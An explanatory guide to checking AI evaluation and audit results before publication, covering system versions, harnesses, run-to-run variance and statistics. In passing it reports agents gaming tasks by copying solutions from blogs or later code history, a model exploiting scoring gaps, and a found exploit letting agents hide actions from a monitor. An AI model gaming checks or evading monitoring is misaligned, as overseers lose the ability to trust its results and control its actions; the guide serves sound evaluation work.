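# Checks to run before publishing the results of an AI audit or evaluation

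## What is checked before an AI evaluation is published?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system, with a rule for scoring what the system does. It usually leads to a published claim: a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks that many evaluators share), a rate at which the system did something, or a verdict such as "safe to release". Developers use these claims when deciding on a release, and customers, regulators and journalists repeat them. Even if the evaluator runs every task carefully, a mistake in any of the steps between the last task and the published sentence can make the claim wrong. The checks before publication cover those steps. Whoever does them compares the draft claim with the test records to see whether the records support it.

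### From the test to the claim

A model's name identifies only part of the system an evaluator tests. The system is everything that produced the tested behaviour: the model version, its settings and instructions, the tools it can use, and its safeguards, which are the refusals and filters that limit what a deployed system will do. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that they take actions as well as give answers. The software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold, gives it tasks, tools and memory and carries out its actions.

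Two systems with the same name can differ in any of these parts. The *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government bodies, warns that companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one company may store the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power. An evaluator who does not know this may publish a result about a weakened copy.

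The system then works through the tasks. Each attempt at a task is a run, and evaluators often repeat tasks because the same system can behave differently from one run to the next. Every run produces a transcript, the full record of inputs, outputs and actions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of hacking skill with 40 tasks and ten runs of each, or 400 runs in total. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several of them, the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, which meant that scores intended to measure skill partly measured willingness. The researchers could not determine how often this had happened by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", because the models phrased their refusals in many different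 ways, so they had to build a more careful classifier.

Problems in a run can also inflate a system's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which agents found the solutions to security challenges on blogs, or copied a bug fix from the later history of the code they were supposed to repair. The final answer was correct each time, and only the transcript showed where it came from.

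The judge that scores each transcript may be a person, a program or a language model, and all of them make errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of tasks for agents, that led to an underestimate of 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the judge is a language model, its errors may all skew the results in the same direction. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that counts refusals and regularly misclassifies some kinds of answer. More runs would not help, because the same faulty judge would score them, but people can find the error by checking a sample of the outputs.

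The evaluator next combines the scores into one or a few figures. To calculate a rate, the evaluator divides the number of events by a denominator, the number of runs, tasks or other units in which the event could have occurred. There is usually more than one defensible way to combine the same scores. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. Its average score is 80%, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees one without its definition cannot tell whether the agent succeeds reliably or only after repeated attempts.

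A figure is also of little use unless readers know how much evidence is behind it. ISED gives the example of a score of 83 correct answers out of 100, for which the 95% confidence interval (the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions) runs from 74% to 89%. A rival model with 87 correct answers may therefore be no better. News coverage tends to omit this information. UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, reported that the testing company Gray Swan had caught one model exploiting gaps in its scoring at a rate of 0.8% "across 25 scenarios", but did not give the number of runs. One run in 25 would be 4%, so there must have been many more runs than scenarios, but the reader cannot work out how many.

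The scope of a result, meaning the systems, behaviours, conditions and dates to which it applies, is most easily lost in the last step, when someone writes the sentence that states the result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. It illustrates the problem with an invented clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small older model, without tools, web search or a reasoning mode, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and clinicians and policymakers take the claim from the newspaper. The paper did not rerun any of the real evaluations with newer models, so its figure counts conclusions that are broader than the tests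 behind them, and some of those conclusions may still be true.

### Comparing the sentence with the records

The check works backward from the published words to the transcripts. If the draft names a model, there should be a record of the exact version and settings. If it gives a percentage, someone should be able to produce the numerator, the denominator and the runs counted in each. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, likewise covers how a report ties its conclusions to the evidence and to decision criteria the evaluator set beforehand.

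These checks are impossible without records of the runs. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the tested model and any model that acted as judge, along with the model version, provider, evaluation code version and all relevant settings. It also advises them to label each run by its purpose so that trial runs don't get mixed in with the final results. Evaluators also need to record any deletions. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis, but note that whether to do so depends on what the analysis is for. The choice can greatly affect a published rate, because runs that end early may differ from those that finish.

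Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to check the logs even when a test is well designed, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some behaviour does not affect the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. They concede that methods for reading logs are imperfect. Checking the logs also cannot supply evidence that the test never produced. If the check reveals a gap in the evidence, the evaluator can run more tests or make a narrower claim.

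### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The conclusions that the records can support depend on what the evaluation was meant to measure. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a version meant to find the upper limit of a harmful capability, usually before the developer has added safeguards. Evaluators may try to reach that limit with further training, better prompts and extra tools, a process called elicitation. A low score after weak elicitation shows only that the system did not do the task under those conditions.

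A safeguard evaluation measures how much of a harmful capability users can still access once refusals and filters are in place. Testers mostly use prompts, including some designed to bypass refusals. The result applies only to the protections tested, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the evaluation when the developer changes those protections, trains the model further or adds a tool.

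Propensity, unlike capability, is how often a system does something when it could. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, an older model that usually declined to write harmful or discriminatory text, although users who got around its refusals showed that it could. A propensity evaluation therefore needs situations in which the behaviour is possible and the system has a choice. For example, if an agent has no permission to delete files, never deleting one is little evidence of restraint.

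A refusal counts as a success in an evaluation of safeguards, but in a capability evaluation it lowers the score and interferes with the measurement. An evaluator who carries a refusal rate from one to the other may reverse its meaning. In practice the categories of evaluation overlap, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA points out, and a test of coding ability may happen to reveal something about a model's honesty. That observation can be worth publishing if the report makes clear that the test had a different purpose.

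### Evaluations and audits

An audit examines an AI system, or its developer's practices, against stated questions or criteria. It is broader than an evaluation and often includes evaluations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They warn against drawing conclusions about the whole from testing one component in isolation. They also distinguish evaluation, which for them covers any measurement or analysis of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true.

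According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI in July and August 2026, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found, among other things, an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes. A careful report would include the fact that the fixes were unverified, since OpenAI's statement alone doesn't show that the flaws are fixed.

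Readers can't tell from the word "audit" who did the work, because definitions differ. In the frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, a third party always does the work. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also counts examinations that an organisation carries out on itself or pays a contractor to do.

### Who publishes, and who relies on the results

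Developers publish evaluation results in system cards, the reports that often accompany a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how these can give little detail on how the developer reached the results. Voluntary reporting standards exist, but evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what a report has to include. Outside evaluators such as METR and Gray Swan also publish reports, as do government institutes such as UK AISI, whose stated purpose in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is to inform governments about the safety of the most advanced systems. Academics publish by far the most studies. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from just over four years that met their criteria for an evaluation of language models.

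Outside evaluators often work in a hurry. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with the model Astra before its release instead of the five OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment. A short test can still give a sound result, but the published claim has to be as narrow as the test.

The readers of evaluation results are more varied than the publishers. Developers use the results to decide whether a model needs more fixes before release. Brundage and colleagues name users, investors, insurers and policymakers as people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Lawmakers may soon rely more on the results, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Hardly any of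 these readers will open a transcript, so most will see only the sentence that states the result and perhaps a table.

### An invented example: Agent K

The following draft claim is invented, as are the agent and all the records behind it:

> Agent K is safe. It took unauthorised actions in 2% of tests.

The evaluator tested Agent K with and without internet access, and counts the runs in each condition together as a cohort. A language model judged the runs and flagged those in which it found an unauthorised action.

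| Record | Without internet access | With internet access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 80 | 32 |
| Runs started | 400 | 160 |
| Runs dropped at the time limit | 0 | 60 |
| Runs scored | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged runs | 2 | 8 |
| Tasks with a flagged run | 1 | 4 |

The tested build dates from 1 May and ran at medium reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The released build dates from 2 June and runs at high effort.

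Nearly every word of the two-sentence draft needs checking. "Agent K" could mean the May build or the June build, and readers will assume it means the one on sale. "Tests" could mean tasks or runs, and the evaluator has to decide how to treat the 60 runs that never received a score. Someone has to find out which counts produced the 2%, and whether one figure can describe the agent both with and without internet access. Both flagged runs without internet access come from a single task, so a new set of tasks might have given a different result. The label "unauthorised" came from a language model, and there is no record that a person read any of the transcripts, flagged or unflagged. "Safe" is based on a count of one kind of behaviour, and the draft applies it to Agent K without naming a task, a tool or a date.

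## Which system exactly was tested?

The two builds of Agent K share a name, as do many versions of real AI systems. Before checking anything else in the draft, the evaluator has to establish which version and settings produced the results. Ten items usually identify a system well enough for someone else to repeat the test. Several involve tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

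| Item | What to record | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The provider's full name for the model, with any date or version number | One family name can cover models of very different ability |
| Test dates | The first and last day of the runs | The provider may change the model and keep the name |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | One added instruction can lower quality on many tasks |
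| Reasoning effort | The setting, and whether it was the default | More effort usually raises both scores and costs |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and other controls on how randomly the model picks its words | They change the answers and how much the answers vary |
| Tools | Each tool and what the agent may do with it | An agent that can run code may write a program to solve the task |
| Harness | Its name and version, and how it handles memory | A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to start again at each step |
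| Token budget | Limits on input, output and total work | The agent may run out before it finishes |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and any attempt to bypass them | Refusals lower a capability score |
| Serving provider | The company running the model, and the numerical precision if known | Providers may shorten the input limit or compress the model |

The identifier has to be the exact string the provider uses, such as "claude-opus-4-7". Gringras and Salahshoor surveyed academic evaluations and found 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 in which the most capable model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only "ChatGPT" as the model, though that product has run on many models. The researchers counted these papers as GPT-3.5 Turbo under a rule they had set in advance. Some of them may have tested a much better model, but readers can't tell.

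### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. On a single day in September 2026, the benchmark's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the runs used different harnesses.

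The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and costs:

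| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness but very little on the Provider Adapter, so a report that gave the effort but not the harness would omit the more important of the two. More effort didn't always help, since Astra did worse on the Standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning.

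OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a likely explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

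ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

Both headline scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now reports both scores, with labels. If a draft compares Astra with a competitor's model, 62.7% is the figure to use. The 99.9% score is closer to what a customer could expect on similar games with OpenAI's recommended settings.

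Many readers saw only one of the two scores. OpenAI announced the 99.9% in a sentence that did not mention a harness. TNW later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a widely repeated comparison set that score against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra still leads, but by 55 percentage points instead of 92.

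### Changes behind an unchanged name

In the Astra case, the evaluator chose the harness and knew about the difference. A provider can also change a system without telling the people testing or using it.

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, and it removed the instruction four days later.

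The Decoder reported that none of this affected the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March and published the result as a finding about Claude Code would have described a different system from the one Claude Code's users had, even though the model's name was the same in both.

Anthropic wrote that neither its internal use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the complaints at first. It had tested the word limits for weeks without seeing any loss of quality, and only a broader set of tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to InfoQ (2026). An evaluator who finds no change on a few tasks should therefore not claim that the system stayed the same.

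In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months to find out how common silent changes are. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve.

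No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply to the researchers, and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers counted only large, abrupt shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones. Some of the shifts they did count may be harmless, since one seems to have come from a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens.

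The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an evaluation that uses one endpoint for a month has about a 7% chance of encountering a change, and one that compares ten endpoints over the same month has about a 50% chance of encountering at least one. These figures are rough because they assume that changes are independent and equally likely at every endpoint, but rates differed a lot between providers.

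Some changes may be deliberate. *KBF* (2026) concerns relay services, which forward requests to other companies' models and can save money by quietly using a cheaper model. This is hard to detect without accusing honest providers, because they also serve the same model in different ways. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for these differences. Its false alarms stayed within their limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried, and it detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

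Accidental problems are probably a greater concern for most evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several ways a provider, or an evaluator running the model on their own computers, can end up with a degraded copy. They include bugs in the software that runs the model and mistakes in the template that formats its conversations. The problem may not be obvious from average scores.

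### The check, step by step

The check has four steps, and the third has to begin before the main test does.

1. Take all ten items from the run logs, because people tend to remember the settings they planned to use. If a setting changed partway through, the runs before and after the change are separate cohorts.
2. Find every name for the system in the draft, including those in the title, summary, tables and chart labels. Each has to match the logs or be a short form that the draft defines.
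3. Run a small, fixed set of tasks before the main test and again after it, with identical settings. Compare the first set of scores with any the developer has published, and the second set with the first.
4. Compare the tested configuration with the one that readers can use, item by item, and state the differences in the report. STREAM, a reporting standard for developers, also has a rule on model versions.

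The third step detects only large changes unless the evaluator does many runs. Suppose the fixed set has 20 tasks, and the evaluator runs each five times at the start and five times at the end. The system succeeds in 80 of the first 100 runs and 72 of the last 100, a fall of eight percentage points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that fall is about plus or minus 12 points, so the system may not have changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, the evaluator would need about 2,900 runs at each end.

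A cheaper and more sensitive method is available for some models. Before a language model picks the next token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this several times on each of two occasions and calculate

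S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the first and second occasion, and n is the number of different tokens that came up. Because log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, they need to know how large S would be by chance. They pool the replies from both occasions, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate S for each split. If hardly any random split gives an S as large as the real one, the system has probably changed.

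The researchers tried this method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The method could detect a single step of further training. Averaged over all the alterations, it did only slightly better than a test with 100 algebra questions, and the confidence intervals overlapped. But at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly check for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

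The method needs log probabilities, but the researchers got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Because it checks a one-token reply, it can also miss a change that only affects later text, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. For endpoints that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes finding prompts for which the model gives two next tokens almost equal probability. The evaluator can monitor those prompts, since even a tiny change to the model can change which token it picks.

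None of these methods can show what changed or whether it matters for the tasks in the evaluation. If a check suggests that the system changed, the evaluator can ask the provider, repeat some of the main tasks, and report the results from before and after the change separately. If the change affects the main result, it is safest to rerun the evaluation.

### What published papers leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor's survey, *Frontier Lag*, gives an idea of how often published evaluations would fail this check. They found 112,303 papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. They then used a language model to select, from the titles and abstracts, the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding. They also used it to extract what each paper reported about the test, using the full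 text for the 4,766 papers where it was available.

Of the full texts that could be checked for a test date, 18.4% gave one. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. Among 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or about 1.2%, disclosed every configuration item that applied to the model tested.

The researchers also measured how far the tested models trailed the best ones available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year.

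The size of this gap is uncertain, largely because few papers say when the test took place. Where the date was missing, the researchers assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a full year. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The models were behind the frontier in every version of the analysis, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

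It is fine to test an older model, and a hospital that uses one may want that result. The problem arises when the paper does not identify the model or draws a conclusion about AI in general. The estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew such a general conclusion is uncertain. The two researchers labelled a sample of abstracts themselves, and a language model directed by one of them settled their disagreements. The estimate would have been 50.2% with only one researcher's labels and 58.6% with only the other's.

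Gringras and Salahshoor list other limits. Their search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in two of the subject areas they checked. The papers with available full texts were not a random sample and overrepresented medicine and education. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI tended to use models further behind the frontier, and found no clear difference.

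They propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, which has 13 items:

- Items 1 to 3 identify the model: its exact version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the test.
- Items 4 to 6 cover why the researchers chose that model from its family, what level of capability they claim to have tested, and what they compared it with.
- Items 7 to 11 are the reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding and prompts.
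- Items 12 and 13 cover the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

Journal editors would reject a submission without review if it failed certain items on the checklist, but the paper describing the checklist and the separate specification give different lists of these items. The paper lists the exact model version (item 1), the claimed level of capability (item 5) and, where it applies, the reasoning mode (item 7). For example, a study of the small model gpt-5.4-mini that claimed to test frontier capability would fail item 5. The specification and the template for journals list the model version and the test dates (items 1 and 3). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the rules. Until they do, authors can satisfy both versions by reporting all four items, which should take only a few sentences.

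Neither rule would have prevented the confusion over Astra. A paper could name GPT-6 Astra, give the date, claim to test frontier capability and say that reasoning was on, and still report either 62.7% or 99.9%. The full checklist covers the harness under item 10, but neither rule would reject a paper for omitting it. None of the 13 item titles mentions safeguards, which matter a great deal in tests of dangerous capabilities. The checklist is a useful minimum for academic papers, but evaluators of agents need to report more.

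### Agent K's two builds

The draft about Agent K fails at the second step because it gives the name without a version. The logs contain only runs of the May build, at medium reasoning effort, but the released June build runs at high effort. The evaluator should check whether the developer also changed the system prompt, tools or safeguards between the builds.

Nobody can tell from the existing runs whether the June build takes unauthorised actions more or less often than the May build. At high effort, it might notice more often that an action is forbidden, but it might also be more persistent when blocked and find a forbidden route that the May build missed. The June build could behave differently even at the same effort.

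The best solution is to repeat the evaluation with the June build at high effort, since that is the system people will use. To find out why the results differ, the evaluator can also run the May build at high effort. A difference between the May build's results at the two settings would point to effort, and a difference between the two builds at high effort would point to the other changes.

If there is no time or money for new runs, the evaluator can still publish the May results with a statement such as this:

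> These results are for the 1 May build of Agent K at medium reasoning effort. The released build, which dates from 2 June and runs at high effort, has not gone through this evaluation.

The statement belongs next to the result, and the title and summary need the build date as well.

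## Would the same test give the same result again?

If the evaluator tests the May build of Agent K again with the same settings, the new rate will probably differ from the old one. The evaluator needs to know how large such differences can be before publishing either rate.

A repeated test can give a different result for four reasons. The agent may behave differently when it gets the same task again. A new set of tasks may be easier or harder than the old set. The agent may respond differently when the same request is reworded. The computing environment may change, for example because a website has new content or a server is slow. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave agents 120 seconds per question and counted timeouts as wrong answers, so a slow connection could have lowered an agent's accuracy.

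Each source of variation needs its own check. Repeating the same 80 tasks shows how much the agent's results vary on those tasks, but not whether the tasks themselves were unusual.

### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested whether one run per task is enough at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most probable next token. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix reported problems in real software. They ran each of three open-weight models with two harnesses, at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developer suggests. Ten passes through the benchmark for each of the 12 configurations gave 60,000 runs.

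Across ten passes, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this gap. For example, on one harness, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at a temperature of 0.6, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at zero.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. An agent's output becomes part of its next input, so one changed word may lead it to open a different file and then try a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task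 often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero on the same harness. An evaluator who chose zero to get repeatable results would have underestimated the model and still seen the score vary between runs.

These differences are large enough to make an agent look improved when it isn't. If the standard deviation of a single pass is 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, two identical agents can score four points apart. Averaging five passes for each agent keeps most chance differences within two points. Scores usually vary more on benchmarks with fewer than 500 tasks.

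Scores on individual tasks can vary between runs far more than the average score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 even though the software started in the same state each time. On an expense claim task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. Someone who saw only Qwen's best run might think it could do the task reliably.

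### Two meanings of a 70% score

An agent that scores 70% may pass the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may have a 70% chance of passing each task. The average is the same, but the results of five runs per task are very different, assuming that the runs of each task are independent:

| | The same 70% of tasks always pass | Every task passes 70% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
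| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 70% | 17% |

The figures in the last column are 1 − 0.3⁵ and 0.7⁵. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why the difference matters. An operator can identify the tasks an agent always fails and keep the agent away from them, but if the failures are random, the operator can't tell which attempt will go wrong.

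Evaluators use two measures to distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with c successes in m runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, for example, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two failures and 21 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%.

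Real agents fall between the two extremes. On one harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had always solved the same tasks, all three figures would have been 34.4%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. It solved some tasks consistently, but its results on many others varied between runs.

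The measure should fit the claim. Pass@k suits a test of whether a system can help with an attack, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. Pass^k is more informative for an agent that handles refunds without supervision. A report should always give k, since pass@k rises with k for any agent that has some chance of success on a task.

### Repeats of one task are not independent

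All the runs of a task share whatever makes that task easy or hard, so a fifth run of an old task usually adds less information than one run of a new task. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. When ρ is 0, the tasks do not differ and every run counts as an independent run, while at 1 each task gives the same result every time and repeat runs add no information. The number of runs divided by the design effect is the number of independent runs that would give the same information.

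Agent K did 80 tasks without internet access, five times each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 400 runs give as much information as about 133 independent ones. Running every task five more times would raise that number only to about 145, while using the same 400 extra runs on 80 new tasks would raise it to about 267.

The 0.5 is an assumption, because two flagged runs are too few to estimate ρ. It is plausible given the values that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, mostly from 64 runs of each question. These ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions can require web searches, files and many steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents. Over the GAIA range, Agent K's 400 runs would be equivalent to between about 98 and 180 independent ones. But the measured values describe how correct answers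 cluster, and unauthorised actions may cluster more or less strongly.

Mustahsan and colleagues give two formulas for the uncertainty of an average score, and only one accounts for this clustering. The first divides by the total number of runs as if they were all independent, which makes the result look too certain when tasks differ. The correct one is

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

where n is the number of tasks, σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. With 400 runs and ρ at 0.5, the standard error is about 65% lower with 100 tasks and four runs each than with ten tasks and 40 runs each.

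The researchers also propose trusting an improvement in accuracy only if ρ rises too. This is too strict, because ρ depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on the agent's consistency. An agent that had a 95% chance of passing each task would have a ρ of 0 even though it rarely failed.

### Accuracy on these tasks or on tasks like them

Whether an evaluator needs more tasks or more repeats depends on what the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

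The same number may be the best estimate of an agent's score on the tested tasks and on similar tasks, but the uncertainty is different. Suppose an agent scores 70% on 80 tasks with five runs each, and ρ is 0.5. For those 80 tasks, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way, since only the variation between runs matters. For similar tasks, it is about 8 points, because another set of 80 might be easier or harder. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives 4.5 points, which is wrong for both. Readers of the draft about Agent K will assume that its 2% applies to more than the tasks in the test, so they need the margin for similar tasks.

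Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models as one way to estimate generalized accuracy. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The analysis treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. From the results of many models on many questions, it estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how much of the variation lies between questions and how much within them.

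The researchers applied the method to 22 models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two groups of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. The models averaged about 83% on both groups, but their patterns of failure differed. They were more consistent on each individual table question than on each logic question, while their performance varied more from one table question to another.

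Mixed models often give narrower margins of error than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check against the data. No statistical model can make up for tasks that don't represent the intended population. If all 80 of Agent K's tasks involved editing files, the results would provide little evidence of how it handles email.

Evaluators can use the same kind of statistical model when they vary several conditions at once. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own baseline, so the analysis does not treat repeated runs of one prompt as independent evidence about the effect of web search.

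### Changing the wording and the environment

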